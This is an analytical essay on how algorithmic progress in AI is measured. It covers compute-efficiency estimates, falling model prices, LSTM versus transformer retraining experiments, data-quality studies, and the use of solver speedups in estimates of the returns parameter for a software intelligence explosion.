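A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50 percent on it. The scale's zero is the difficulty of WinoGrande, a test of everyday reasoning with a slope of 1. GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65, so the formula predicts WinoGrande scores of 83 and 93 percent. That gap is small for two models released more than two years apart, and their scores differ much more on harder benchmarks. Models can be compared on one scale only because many of them were tested on several of the same benchmarks.

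Capability on this scale rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of training computation F, so the model for progress is C = k × ln F + b. The constant k is the value of extra computation, and b is the quality of the methods. To estimate k, the researchers used three families of LLaMA models from Meta, because the models within a family share one training recipe and differ mainly in size. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models of their time, b rose by 0.297 a year. To gain that much capability from computation alone, ln F would have to rise by 0.297/0.168, or 1.77, and

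exp(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6.

The computation needed for a given capability thus fell about sixfold a year. But each family has only four models, and the three families disagree:

| Family used to estimate k | k | Rise in b per year | Gain per year (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 0.30 | 5 (2 to 10) |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 4 (1 to 10) |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 20 (7 to 50) |

The full range is therefore 1 to 50. A small change in k has a large effect because k enters the calculation twice. With a smaller k, less of the rise in capability is attributed to larger training runs and more to better methods. Each unit of the gain attributed to better methods also converts into more computation. The researchers were suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 result but had no strong reason to drop it.

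Their answer also depends on which models they count. If they follow the models with the best methods instead of the most capable ones, the gain is about 9 a year, with estimates from 3 to 40. Other choices in the scale are arbitrary. For example, splitting one benchmark in two would double its weight. A single number also doesn't show specialization. Claude models do better than the scale predicts on a coding benchmark, and Gemini models do better than it predicts on one that uses images. Like the 2024 study, the calculation assumes that progress is the same for any amount of computation.

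Estimates are even higher when they drop the statistical model and track only the training run that reaches each capability level with the least computation. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) uses this method and estimates 16- to 60-fold progress a year for models from 2023 to 2025. The first model to reach a level always counts, however inefficient its training was, and an inefficient first model exaggerates the progress that follows. Solver comparisons have the same bias when the tester picks problems on which the old solver happened to be slow. In an extreme case that Ho describes, GPT-5 appeared about a month after Grok 4 with similar performance and about a fifth of the training computation. A fivefold gain every month would compound to 5¹², or 244 million, in a year.

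Distillation, the training of a small model on the output of a larger "teacher" model, also distorts these comparisons. One early distilled model kept 97 percent of its teacher's abilities with 3 percent of the training computation. The usual accounting leaves out the computation used to train the teacher, so the saving looks like a 30-fold algorithmic gain. The *Rosetta Stone* study therefore excluded models that their developers had disclosed as distilled.

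### What a falling price contains

Companies often keep their training computation secret, but they have to publish prices. Users pay for each token a model reads or writes, so anyone who records the number of tokens can easily work out the cost of answering all the questions in a benchmark.

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, combined such records with archived prices from April 2024 to late 2025. They estimated that the price of models with equal scores fell by a factor of 5.3 a year on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and by a factor of 11.7 a year on a set of mathematics competition problems. For a software engineering benchmark, they had only 13 data points, and the 90 percent interval includes no price decline.

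To isolate algorithms, they made two adjustments. They kept only open-weight models, which any company can download and host, on the theory that competition keeps the price of these close to cost. This lowered the annual factors to 4.6 and 4.7. They then removed a 30 percent annual decline in the cost of hardware by multiplying by 0.7, which leaves 3.2 and 3.3. (The source that they cite for hardware gives a 30 percent rise in performance per dollar, to judge by its title. That is a 23 percent fall in cost and would leave about 3.5.)

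The remaining factor of 3 depends heavily on which models are included. The regression uses only those that offered a better score or a lower price than any earlier model. With all open-weight models included, the hardware-adjusted factor is 1.9 for the mathematics problems and 0.85 for the science questions, where the adjusted price at a given quality rose slightly. Gundlach and colleagues prefer the restricted set because a sensible buyer would choose from it, and because many developers aim at speed or other abilities that the benchmark does not measure.

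*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), published for Epoch AI in September, estimated a much faster rate of progress. It tracked the lowest price of reaching given scores on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games, and found that this price fell 47 percent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In the most striking example, the cost of scoring 75 percent on GPQA Diamond fell from 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents less than 18 months later.

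That example works out at about 80-fold a year, six times the average rate, because prices fall fastest just after a model first reaches a performance level. Roodman and Bye estimate that prices fall 66 percent a quarter at first, or 75-fold a year, and 32 percent a quarter two years later, or 4.7-fold a year. An average over many targets thus depends on how many of them were reached recently. One explanation they suggest is that the first company to reach a level can charge a premium until competitors arrive. If so, part of the early fall comes from shrinking profit margins rather than better algorithms.

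A price also depends on how fully a company uses its chips and whether its investors will cover losses. Nils Lehr, a reader of the post, objected that AI companies have sold at a loss on an unprecedented scale, so the true cost has probably fallen more slowly than prices. An older example shows that training costs can also fall much faster than the number of operations. Hernandez and Brown report that competitors in a contest called DawnBench cut the cost of training an image network to ResNet-50's accuracy from $2,323 to $12.60 in less than a year, a factor of 184. The number of operations needed for that accuracy fell only tenfold in four years. Cheaper cloud computing and better use of the chips must have accounted for much of the difference.

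Using more tokens can offset a lower price per token. Reasoning models write long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, and each step costs money. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) presents an index built from 21,024 posted prices over 2025 and 2026. The price of a token fell about 10 percent a year for the same model and halved each year at equal quality, but the price of a completed task stopped falling.

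Zhu's twofold annual fall in prices is far slower than Roodman and Bye's thirteenfold one, presumably in part because Zhu's covers the whole market and theirs follows the cheapest model at each level. Zhu's rate also depends on which benchmarks are included. When Zhu recalculated the index without benchmarks whose questions might have leaked into the models' training data, the ranking of the models barely changed, with a correlation of 0.998. But the annual rate, 0.73 on a logarithmic scale, changed by 0.49, because the index depends on how far apart the models are as well as on their order.

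## 2025–2026: Retraining old language-model methods

Regressions on published models cannot easily separate the effect of good methods from that of large budgets, because the developers chose both. Experimenters can avoid this problem by training an old kind of network and a new kind on the same text and counting the operations each needs to reach the same loss. Gundlach and colleagues did this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, released in November 2025 and revised a year later. Their experiment is the closest language-model equivalent of running old solver releases on a modern computer.

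"On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI" (2025) examines the sources of the estimated 22,000-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Its experiments accounted for less than a tenfold gain. The paper attributes most of the rest to a few improvements that save a far larger share of computation in big training runs than in small ones.

### Old and new networks on the same text

Before 2017, many of the best language models were long short-term memory networks (LSTMs). An LSTM reads a text one token at a time and stores what it has read in a fixed-size memory. A transformer can look back directly at every earlier token in its window. Gundlach and colleagues built two transformers, and an LSTM with settings from a 2017 study. The "modern" transformer has the features of recent open models. The "retro" transformer is the same network with older versions of four parts: the function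 each unit applies to its input, the step that keeps the network's internal numbers in a workable range, the encoding of each token's position, and the schedule for shrinking the weight updates during training.

All of these networks were much smaller than the largest GPT-2 of 2019, which had 1.5 billion parameters. The transformers had between 1.6 and 29 million parameters, and the LSTMs had between 1.6 and 11.2 million. The team trained them on eight GPUs, using text from C4, a public collection of web pages.

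A network that assigns equal probability to all 50,257 tokens in its vocabulary has a loss of 10.8. The easier target was a loss of 5.3, which corresponds to a choice among about 200 equally likely tokens. The harder one was 4.4, or about 81 tokens. Both are poor scores. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that even a perfect model would have a loss of about 1.9 on this text, or about 7 tokens, because text is not fully predictable.

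Like Bixby's recompiled CPLEX releases, the LSTM was tested with some modern help. The 2017 settings included dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training so that it does not memorize a small collection of text. With plenty of web text, dropout only hurts, and removing it improved the loss of one small LSTM from 6.5 to 5.9. The LSTM also had the same tokenizer as the transformers and an equally careful search for the best size of correction during training. The measured gains therefore come from the network and its training procedure, and exclude those from better text and tokenizers, which a developer in 2012 did not have.

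### Parts that depend on one another

To measure individual improvements, the team replaced one part of the modern transformer at a time with an older version and measured how much more computation the model needed to reach the easier target. Most of the newer parts reduced computation by less than a factor of 2. The largest gains, of roughly a factor of 2, came from the optimizer Adam, which turns errors into corrections to the model, and from the placement of the normalization step, which keeps numbers in range.

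In the revised paper, all the changes from the LSTM to the modern transformer together cut the computation by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7, because the product counts gains from interaction twice, as it does in tests that switch off parts of a MIP solver one at a time.

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) traces the double counting in the paper's first version to the changes made to transformers since 2017. Measured separately, these changes multiply to a factor of 3.5, but together they give only 1.3. The overestimate is a factor of 2.7, the same as in the revised totals. Steven Byrnes, an AI researcher, points out in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that the retro and modern transformers were both packages whose parts worked well together. Putting one part from 2017 into a modern network creates a mismatch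 that developers in 2017 didn't face, so the old part looks worse than it was.

Adam's gain may also be partly due to tuning. Gundlach and colleagues found it nearly impossible to train larger transformers with the older rule, stochastic gradient descent, when each batch held more than 128 examples. But they cite a 2025 study that nearly closed the gap between the two by choosing the right settings.

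The team took estimates for other improvements from the literature. Mixture-of-experts networks, which run only some of their parts for each token, gave a factor of about 2, better training text about 3 and better tokenizers about 1.6. Multiplied by the 7.9 from the experiments, these make about 76, which is still nearly 300 times smaller than 22,000.

### A gain that depends on the budget

The short figure of 7.9 hides the computation at which the team measured it. Write f(C) for the compute-equivalent gain at a budget of C operations, meaning how many times more computation the old method needs to match what the new one achieves with C. In the experiments, the part of the loss above the floor of 1.9 fell roughly as a power of the computation. Suppose it is A/C^α for the new method and B/C^β for the old one. The old method matches the new one when it uses C′ operations, where B/C′^β = A/C^α,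 and so

f(C) = C′/C = (B/A)^(1/β) × C^(α/β − 1).

The gain is the same at every scale if the two exponents are equal, and scale-dependent otherwise. If α is 0.10 and β is 0.07, for example, the gain grows as C^0.43, so each tenfold increase in computation multiplies it by 2.7.

The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew from a factor of 7.9 at the easier target to 29 at the harder one. By contrast, the retro and modern transformers improved at nearly the same rate as computation grew, and so did transformers with and without Adam. Modernizing the transformer and using Adam therefore seem to save a constant share of computation at any scale, at least within the range of the experiments.

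Gundlach and colleagues also treat the correction of a planning error as a scale-dependent improvement. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI led by Jared Kaplan recommended spending most of any extra computation on a larger network and only a little on more text. DeepMind's 2022 correction, known as Chinchilla, recommended increasing both equally. The team did not test this by training. They took Chinchilla's formula for the loss as true and worked out how much computation Kaplan's advice wastes at each budget. Their equation gives these values:

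| Operations | Gain from correcting the balance |
|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | 2.6 |
| 10¹⁹ | 1.0 |
| 1.3 × 10²² | 3.7 |
| 2 × 10²³ | 9.4 |
| 10²⁴ | 18 |

The two recipes agree near 10¹⁹ operations, within the range that Kaplan's team had tested, and disagree more and more above it.

The calculation assumes that developers followed Kaplan's advice exactly, but they did not. For GPT-3's budget of about 3 × 10²³ operations, the formula gives a network with about 510 billion parameters. OpenAI used 175 billion parameters and trained the model on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla's loss formula implies that correcting the balance between parameters and training data would have reduced the computation by a factor of about 3 for the real GPT-3, compared with 11 for the version Kaplan's formula recommends. Part of the calculated gain therefore comes from correcting a mistake that OpenAI only partly made.

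### From 29 to 3,360

To compare their results with the 22,000-fold estimate, Gundlach and colleagues extended the fitted curves to a 2023 budget of 1.3 × 10²² operations. In the revised paper, the total gain over the LSTM at that budget is 3,360-fold, or about 2.1-fold a year from 2012. The two scale-dependent changes account for 88 percent of that gain on a logarithmic scale.

This leaves a factor of 6.5 unexplained. Ho and colleagues' preferred fit implies a gain of only about 7,400, which is 2.2 times the revised total.

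The abstract for ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, gives a total of 6,930, as the first version did, and Gundlach and colleagues put the scale-dependent share there at close to 90 percent. A share of 88 percent in 3,360 leaves a factor of about 2.6 for the improvements that work equally well at any scale, the same as in the first version. The scale-dependent part therefore fell by half, from about 2,700 to about 1,270. In the first version, the 2,700 came from multiplying 725, for the move from LSTMs to transformers with Kaplan's balance, by 3.7, for correcting the balance. Since the 3.7 comes from a fixed formula, the drop most likely came from a new fit of the LSTM and transformer curves.

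The measured gaps rose between versions, from 6.28 to 7.9 at the easier target and from 26 to 29 at the harder one. But the ratio between the two gaps fell from 4.1 to 3.7, which also indicates that the advantage grows more slowly with scale in the newer version. The 2023 budget is more than five orders of magnitude larger than those in the experiments, and over that range, lowering the exponent of f by 0.05 cuts the result nearly in half.

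The revised paper's sensitivity range is 485 to 35,860, which includes both the 22,000 and the 7,400. The experiments can thus explain the published estimate, but they would also be consistent with one ten times lower. Anson Ho, who led the 2024 study, described the first version in a post for Epoch AI as "heroically extrapolating" over five orders of magnitude. The LSTM runs all used fewer than 10¹⁷ operations, and Ho notes that the dependence on scale might itself change with scale.

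The 2023 budget is also small compared with those of the largest models. It is a point on a trend line through notable models, and GPT-3 had used about 24 times as much three years earlier. The same curves would give a bigger total at the largest budgets, but that would require a longer extrapolation.

### One series of models, two rates of progress

A scale-dependent improvement makes the measured rate of progress depend on the reference algorithm. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of mixture-of-experts transformers that differ only in size, each trained with more computation than the last. Budgets at the frontier have grown by a factor of about 4.2 a year. With LSTMs as the reference, the gain of this series grows by 63 percent a year. With ordinary transformers as the reference, in which every part runs for every token, it is always 2. An invented series that starts with a gain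 of 1,000 shows the pattern:

| Year | Computation | Gain over LSTMs | Gain over ordinary transformers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1,000 | 2 |
| 2 | 4.2 | 1,630 | 2 |
| 3 | 17.6 | 2,660 | 2 |
| 4 | 74 | 4,330 | 2 |

The third column rises over these four years even though nobody invents anything, because the target gets harder with each larger model and LSTMs fall further behind as it does.

Fixing the target removes this difficulty. The models in the series all use the same method, so they need the same computation to reach any given loss, and measured progress is zero whatever the reference. Changing the reference multiplies all the gains by the same constant, so their growth rate does not change. Hernandez and Brown's AlexNet test uses a fixed target, but a gain at such an easy target may be a poor guide to progress in the runs that developers currently pay for.

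It is less clear whether the 22,000-fold estimate contains this kind of spurious growth. Byrnes argues that it does, because if developers had switched to transformers in 2018 and then only scaled them up, the growing lead over LSTMs would have counted as new algorithmic progress. A reader replied that Ho and colleagues had many models from different years and of different sizes, so their regression should show if later transformers were no better than earlier ones with the same computation. That is right in principle, but computation and publication date rise together in the data, and the fitted equation allows better methods only to multiply the effective size of a network or its text, with the same exponents for LSTMs and transformers. Such a regression can easily attribute the effect of a steeper scaling curve to the passage of time. Ho accepts that much of the measured progress could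 come from scaling up a handful of older ideas.

### What a fixed budget would have shown

Progress looks much slower at a fixed computing budget. Forethought reports that, in the first version's figures, the gain is 21,400-fold at the computation of leading models in 2025 and 155-fold at a constant 10¹⁸ operations. It spreads both gains over 2017 to 2025 and gets doubling times of about 7 and 13 months. *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (Gundlach, 2026) spreads the same 155-fold gain over 2012 to 2023, which gives 1.58-fold a year, or a doubling every 18 months. Over either period, the 155-fold gain comes mostly from a single change, the switch to transformers.

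Forethought also suspects that the first version understates how much depends on scale. Gundlach and colleagues treat the gain from mixture-of-experts networks as a constant factor of 2, but two other studies that Forethought cites found gains that grow with computation. One estimates a factor of 7 at 10²² operations and the other a factor of 20 at 10²⁰. If either is right about this growth, the figures in the right-hand column of the table above should be higher too.

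Small trials can therefore miss good ideas. A researcher who compared the two designs at 10¹⁵ operations in 2017 would have seen a modest gain, no larger than careful tuning can sometimes achieve. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that a shortage of computation would slow the discovery of improvements as well as their use. Forethought agrees that past progress would have been slower without growing budgets, but is more cautious about the future because each new scale may make new ideas worthwhile. Slow past progress at 10¹⁸ operations is therefore weak evidence about what researchers could find at 10²⁷ if budgets stopped growing there.

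### Where the solver comparison holds

On the airlift planning models that Lustig reported, the speedup of CPLEX 8.0 over CPLEX 1.0 rose with model size, although neither program changed. The LSTM and the transformer show the same pattern.

Solver speedups also rise with the time limit, but the resemblance is looser, because nearly all of the rise that Koch and colleagues found came from recording larger numbers for unfinished runs. In the language-model experiments no run fails, since every network ends with some loss. The counterpart of an unfinished run is the large LSTM that nobody trained, which would need over 4 × 10²⁵ operations to match a modern model trained with the 2023 budget. A solver tester would record the time limit for such a run and get a lower bound. Gundlach and colleagues instead estimated the value by extending a curve, so their result could be too high or too low.

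Two solvers that prove optimality on the same problem have reached equivalent results, but two language models with the same loss may have different strengths. The loss is an average over hundreds of thousands of predictions, so one model may be better at grammar and the other at recalling a name from a hundred words earlier. The loss also depends on the test text, so a model trained on better text can be more useful and still score worse on C4. An experiment that matches models by their loss on one text therefore can't properly measure the benefit of better training text.

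### How good was the old baseline?

Poor tuning of the old method is a greater risk here than in the solver comparisons, because the conclusion depends on how the LSTM's curve slopes at sizes nobody tested. Developers have spent years learning how to scale transformers, but Gundlach and colleagues found very little research on scaling LSTMs. They acknowledge that better LSTM settings could narrow the measured gaps or even change the slope. They also left out LSTM variants from after 2018. That suits a study of what researchers knew before transformers, but the result describes the old LSTM rather than the best network of that type.

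All the networks processed passages of only 128 tokens, about a hundred words, and the LSTM's training corrections reached back just 32 tokens. These limits may have mattered less at this size than they would in a large model. A transformer can use earlier tokens directly, which should help more in long texts, so its real advantage could be larger than the measured one.

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition, provides a partial check on the small-scale result. Since 2024, participants have tried to train a network the size of the smallest GPT-2, about 124 million parameters, to a loss of 3.28 on a fixed text as fast as possible. Every record comes with code and a training curve. Gundlach used these records, with the help of AI models, to estimate that the computation needed fell by a factor of about 30 between 2019 and 2026, or 1.61 per year. Tricks that only make the chips run more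 efficiently contributed at most a factor of 1.1 after 2024, so counting operations missed little in this case.

The speedrun's annual rate of 1.61 is close to the 1.58 from the experiments, but the agreement is partly a coincidence. Most of the 1.58 comes from the switch to transformers, which happened before the speedrun's baseline. For 2019 to 2023, the years that both cover, the experiments predict a total gain of 2.85 times, or 30 percent a year, while the speedrun trend implies 6.77 times, or 61 percent a year. Gundlach suspects both that the speedrun's participants over-optimized for the benchmark and that the experiments missed some improvements. The speedrun's founder has said that some of the tricks are unlikely to work in larger models.

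Byrnes also reaches a low estimate, by adding up guesses for the known improvements. Excluding the transformer itself and the corrected balance between network size and training text, the total gain since 2018 is probably less than tenfold by this estimate, or about 30 percent a year. One reader objected that the paper's experiments covered six of more than forty innovations, and listed many from recent Chinese models, including an optimizer called Muon that may alone give a twofold gain. One of the paper's researchers replied that those innovations came after the period the study set out to explain. The reply is fair, but it also means that the low rate at small scale is not evidence about the years since mid-2023.

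### The case for data

Neither tweaks nor scale obviously explains the most recent progress. Ho points out that models improved in the year before February 2026 with little growth in training computation, which better data would explain more easily than scale-dependent algorithms would. Companies had also begun to spend billions of dollars on data.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, chose one published training recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained networks on the combinations with budgets of up to 10¹⁹ operations. Every run used the same tokenizer. Because the texts differed, they could not compare losses, so they scored the networks on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions. At the largest budget, better text contributed a factor of 12.0 and better recipes a factor of 3.7.

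Patel and Han describe the two gains as mostly independent, since adding a recipe effect to a text effect explains 88 percent of the variation in scores. If the gains were also independent in terms of computation, the best recipe with the best text would be 12.0 × 3.7, or 44, times as efficient as the 2019 combination. But they measured a joint gain of 1.57 times a year, or about 15 times over six years. Multiplying the separate gains therefore overstates the total by a factor of 2.9, similar to the gap between 21.7 and 7.9 in the other experiment.

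The credit therefore depends on the order of the improvements, as with software and hardware. If both separate gains are measured from the 2019 combination, improving the text first gives it 92 percent of the total gain on a logarithmic scale, while improving the recipe first leaves 52 percent for the text. The average is 72 percent. The text accounts for more than half of the gain in either order, but only slightly more when the recipe is improved first.

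The result does not contradict the LSTM experiments, which compared losses on one text rather than benchmark scores. In *we run out of data in 2028-2031*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one of the paper's co-authors wrote that the team does not claim that data fills the remaining gap, and that its measure leaves out much of what makes models more capable. Models score higher on the ten multiple-choice tests when their training text resembles the questions. The Pile, a collection that includes legal opinions, patents and computer code, did worse than the simpler 2019 text, and Patel and Han think this is because such material helps little with these tests.

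Some of the apparent gain from better training text comes from using text better. OpenAI probably trained GPT-2 on the same text about ten times. The engineer Andrej Karpathy has since matched the largest GPT-2 on one benchmark using fewer than 30 billion tokens of filtered educational web pages, compared with perhaps 100 billion tokens for the original. Gundlach thinks that better text in a dataset of the same size explains a factor of 2 to 4 of the improvement over the period, and that avoiding repetition and choosing the right amount of text explain much of the rest.

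The gain from data may also shrink with scale. Patel and Han expect filtering to matter less for large networks, which have the capacity to learn from mediocre text as well as good text. Forethought cites a study with a stronger result, in which filtering helped small training runs and hurt large ones. If that holds for other datasets, the factor of 12 applies only at small scale and would fall as training budgets grow, while the transformer's advantage over the LSTM rises.

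## 2010–2026: Solver speedups in AI forecasts

Writers on the future of AI began citing solver speedups soon after *Designing a Digital Future* came out in December 2010. Many were debating the intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI systems improve AI software, the improved systems do better research, and progress keeps accelerating. The 43,000-fold gain on one production-planning model seemed to show how much software could improve on unchanged hardware.

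In October 2011, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and Mark Greaves disputed inventor Ray Kurzweil's forecast that computers would surpass human intelligence by 2045. According to AI Impacts' summary, *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, Allen argued that faster machines are useless without the right software, and that scientists were unlikely to understand the brain well enough by 2045 to write it. Kurzweil (2011) defended the forecast a week later in *Kurzweil responds*, citing the 43,000-fold speedup as part of his evidence for rapid progress in software. Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, cited the same figure and the 30,000-fold speedup for MIP solvers when discussing how a digital mind could improve itself by replacing its own algorithms.

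Critics objected that Kurzweil had picked the largest speedup in a report that covered many areas. Sorting, for instance, had not become 43,000 times faster since the 1960s. Others replied that linear programming is hardly a narrow example, since every industry uses it. That is true, but its wide use doesn't show that its rate of improvement was typical.

The figure that reached the forecasters was also selected in more than one way, since it came from an exceptional model in the best 16 years of LP software progress.

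### Grace's six domains

Katja Grace (2013) looked for a wider sample in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*. She was a visitor at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley that studies risks from advanced AI. Grace reasoned that once intelligence is software, it may improve about as fast as other software. If algorithms reliably become twice as good in six months to five years, an intelligence explosion might take about that long.

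| Domain | Rate of progress | Part due to algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| SAT solvers, 2007–2011 | 5 to 15% a year | all (fixed hardware) |
| MIP solvers, 1991–2007 | speed doubled every year | all (fixed hardware) |
| Chess programs | 50 Elo points a year for four decades | about half |
| Go programs | one handicap stone a year for three decades | about half |
| Physics simulations | exponential growth in effective speed | about half |
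| Factoring large numbers | 5.5 more digits a year for two decades | unclear |
| Machine learning | steeply diminishing gains in accuracy | not estimated |

A lead of 50 Elo points gives a chess player an expected score of about 57 percent. Grace concluded that algorithms had contributed 50 to 100 percent as much to progress as hardware in many of the areas she studied.

The two solver rows differ partly because their rates were measured differently. The MIP rate comes from Bixby's chained CPLEX speedup, while Lodi's direct comparison gives only about 30 percent a year. The SAT rate comes from competitions, whose organizers choose the instances before anyone knows the results. Grace found much faster progress in surveys that chose their instances afterwards. But the SAT comparison covers only instances that some solver finished in two successive competitions, so it leaves out any that became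 solvable in between. Koch and colleagues' factor of 50 for MIPs also leaves out newly solvable instances, where the gains were largest.

The machine learning row depends on the unit used to measure progress. The best reported accuracy in parsing sentences rose only from 90 percent in 1992 to about 93 percent in 2008, though the tests differ. Grace points out that progress that slows on one measure always accelerates on some other. A small gain in a score can also correspond to a large gain in efficiency, as in the language-model regression of Ho and colleagues.

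Grace warned that fast progress attracts attention, so the fields people write about are likely to be those that improved quickly. MIP became a well-known example because its solvers had improved so much, and Grace thought Grötschel's production-planning model was "very likely chosen to exhibit large speedups". The most extreme case in Grace's report is the simulation of magnetic materials, where algorithms brought a ten-million-fold speedup and hardware a thousandfold speedup between 1970 and 1995. Those figures come from a document that argued for more spending on large simulations. Grace therefore trusted competitions more than retrospective surveys and treated many of the other estimates as optimistic, though an optimistic sample can still indicate the upper end of what is possible.

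People who later forecast when AI might transform the economy started with the halving times from Grace and from Hernandez and Brown, then adjusted them by judgement.

*How Fast Do Algorithms Improve* (Thompson and Sherry, 2022) reduced selection bias by collecting algorithms from 57 textbooks and 1,137 research papers, whether or not they had improved. On very large problems, close to half of the algorithm families had hardly improved over several decades. About a quarter had doubled in efficiency every one to three years, and another quarter had doubled more than once a year. Examples chosen for being impressive will come from this last group.

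### Why r = 1 matters

Whether an intelligence explosion is possible depends on how much research progress takes, as well as on the rate of progress. Forecasters account for this with the returns parameter, r, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. For example, if software becomes four times as efficient when cumulative effort doubles, r is 2.

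Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, illustrates the threshold with AI systems that write research papers. At first the available chips can run one system, which writes one paper a month. Two papers double the efficiency of the software, so the same chips can then run two systems. If the second doubling takes 6 papers and the third takes 18, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, so progress slows down and r is about 0.6. If the second and third take 3 and 4.5 papers instead, the three doublings take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, so progress accelerates and r is about 1.7. If each doubling takes twice as many papers as the last, the pace stays constant and r is 1.

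Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, derive r from an equation that the economist Charles Jones proposed for the growth of ideas:

growth rate of A = θ × I^λ / A^β

A is the efficiency of the software, I is the research effort per year and θ is a constant. The exponent λ describes how much extra effort in a given year speeds up progress, and β describes how much harder further gains become as the software improves. The returns parameter is r = λ/β.

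If AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, software that is twice as efficient runs twice as many researchers. I is then proportional to A, and the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ − β). This growth rate rises as the software improves if λ is larger than β, meaning r is above 1, and falls if r is below 1.

With λ = 1, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. Suppose the first doubling takes a month. If r is 0.7, each doubling takes 35 percent longer than the last, but the software improves about 30-fold in a little under a year. If r is 3, each doubling takes 63 percent as long as the last, and the formula gives infinite progress within three months. Eth and Davidson expect physical limits to lower r long before progress becomes infinite.

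The model treats thinking as the only input to research. Researchers also need computation to test their ideas, and the main dispute among forecasters is whether that changes the conclusion.

### Estimates from solvers and other software

To estimate r, Erdil and colleagues needed data on effort as well as progress. For linear programming, they took the ninefold speedup that Koch and colleagues had measured and counted the authors of papers on the subject in OpenAlex, a database of publications. They treated SAT solvers and two branches of machine learning the same way. For chess, they had 255 data points on the strength of the program Stockfish:

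| Field | Progress | r by dividing growth rates | r by the fuller method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear programming | ninefold in 20 years | 1.51 | 1.08 (0.25 to 3.10) |
| SAT solvers | doubling every 2 years | 4.17 | 3.54 (1.28 to 6.90) |
| Computer vision | doubling every 9 months | 1.45 | 1.44 (0.82 to 2.42) |
| Reinforcement learning | doubling every 11 months | 1.66 | 1.58 (0.46 to 3.67) |
| Chess (Stockfish) | 55% a year | 2.4 | 0.83 (standard error 0.15) |

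The figures in brackets are 90 percent intervals, except for chess. Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error, and its row measures how much practice the program needs.

The LP estimate provides little information about LP solvers. With a single data point, Erdil and colleagues had to start from a prior, an assumed distribution of plausible values. The median of their prior for r was 1, and the data moved it to 1.08. The number of authors is also a doubtful measure of effort, since small commercial teams write most of the fastest solvers.

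The SAT estimate, the highest of the five, is based on an assumed speedup, not a measured one. Erdil and colleagues applied the usual two-year doubling time for hardware to algorithms, because Fichte and colleagues had found the two about equally important. Using Grace's 5 to 15 percent a year instead, with the same growth in the number of authors, gives an r of only about 0.6 to 1.7 by simple division, a range that includes 1. This range may be too low, because the competitions cover a shorter period and leave out newly solvable instances.

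Chess has the best data, and there the choice of statistical method determines whether the estimate falls above or below the threshold of 1. Simple division assumes that effort and efficiency have both grown at steady rates for a long time. Stockfish's history does not fit that assumption, partly because the program improved abruptly in 2020, when its developers added a small neural network. The estimate of 0.83 allows for this, but its standard error is 0.15, so the data do not rule out 1. Effort here is measured in tests per day on a shared platform, which reflects computation more than thinking.

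Eth and Davidson used all five estimates and added one for algorithms in general. The median family in Thompson and Sherry's collection improved by 28 percent a year, while the number of programmers and computer science graduates in the United States grew by about 7 percent a year, which gives an r of about 4. Eth and Davidson call this estimate questionable. The 28 percent figure also depends heavily on which families are in the sample. Close to half of them hardly improved, so the median family is one of the slowest of those that did, and a few more stagnant families would have brought the median close to zero.

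They then raised their estimate for AI software because gains from training, fine-tuning and faster operation multiply, and because efficiency figures do not capture new abilities. Each adjustment might double r. Their best guess was 1 to 4, which they lowered to 0.5 to 2 if the stock of chips stops growing. A follow-up, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, gives about a 60 percent probability that such an explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20 percent probability that it would compress more than ten.

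Ho, who co-wrote the 2024 survey, has since become more cautious about this method. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill find the evidence for an r above 1 suggestive but highly uncertain, because the data are weak and the Jones equation probably leaves out important parts of the process.

### CPLEX on both sides of the threshold

The CPLEX measurements show how much an estimate of r can depend on the way a tester averages running times. Nobody has published the research effort behind the releases, so the following example is hypothetical. Suppose cumulative effort doubled eight times between CPLEX 1.2 in 1991 and CPLEX 11.0 in 2007, a 256-fold increase. Then r is the base-2 logarithm of the speedup, divided by eight:

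| Measure of the speedup | Factor | Doublings | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct comparison | 67.9 | 6.1 | 0.76 |
| Direct, without models that neither release solved | about 360 | 8.5 | 1.06 |
| Chained | 29,000 | 14.8 | 1.85 |

If AI systems improved themselves with these returns, starting from a doubling time of one month, an r of 0.76 would make each doubling take 24 percent longer than the last. Software would improve about 80-fold in the first year and more slowly after that. An r of 1.85 would make each doubling take 27 percent less time than the last, and the formula would reach infinity in less than four months. The middle row gives nearly steady exponential growth.

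The assumption about effort matters just as much. Every row gives an r above 1 if effort doubled fewer than six times, and below 1 if it doubled more than 15 times. If effort grew as fast as the number of LP authors, about 7.5 percent a year, it doubled less than twice in those 16 years, and even the direct factor gives an r of about 3.6.

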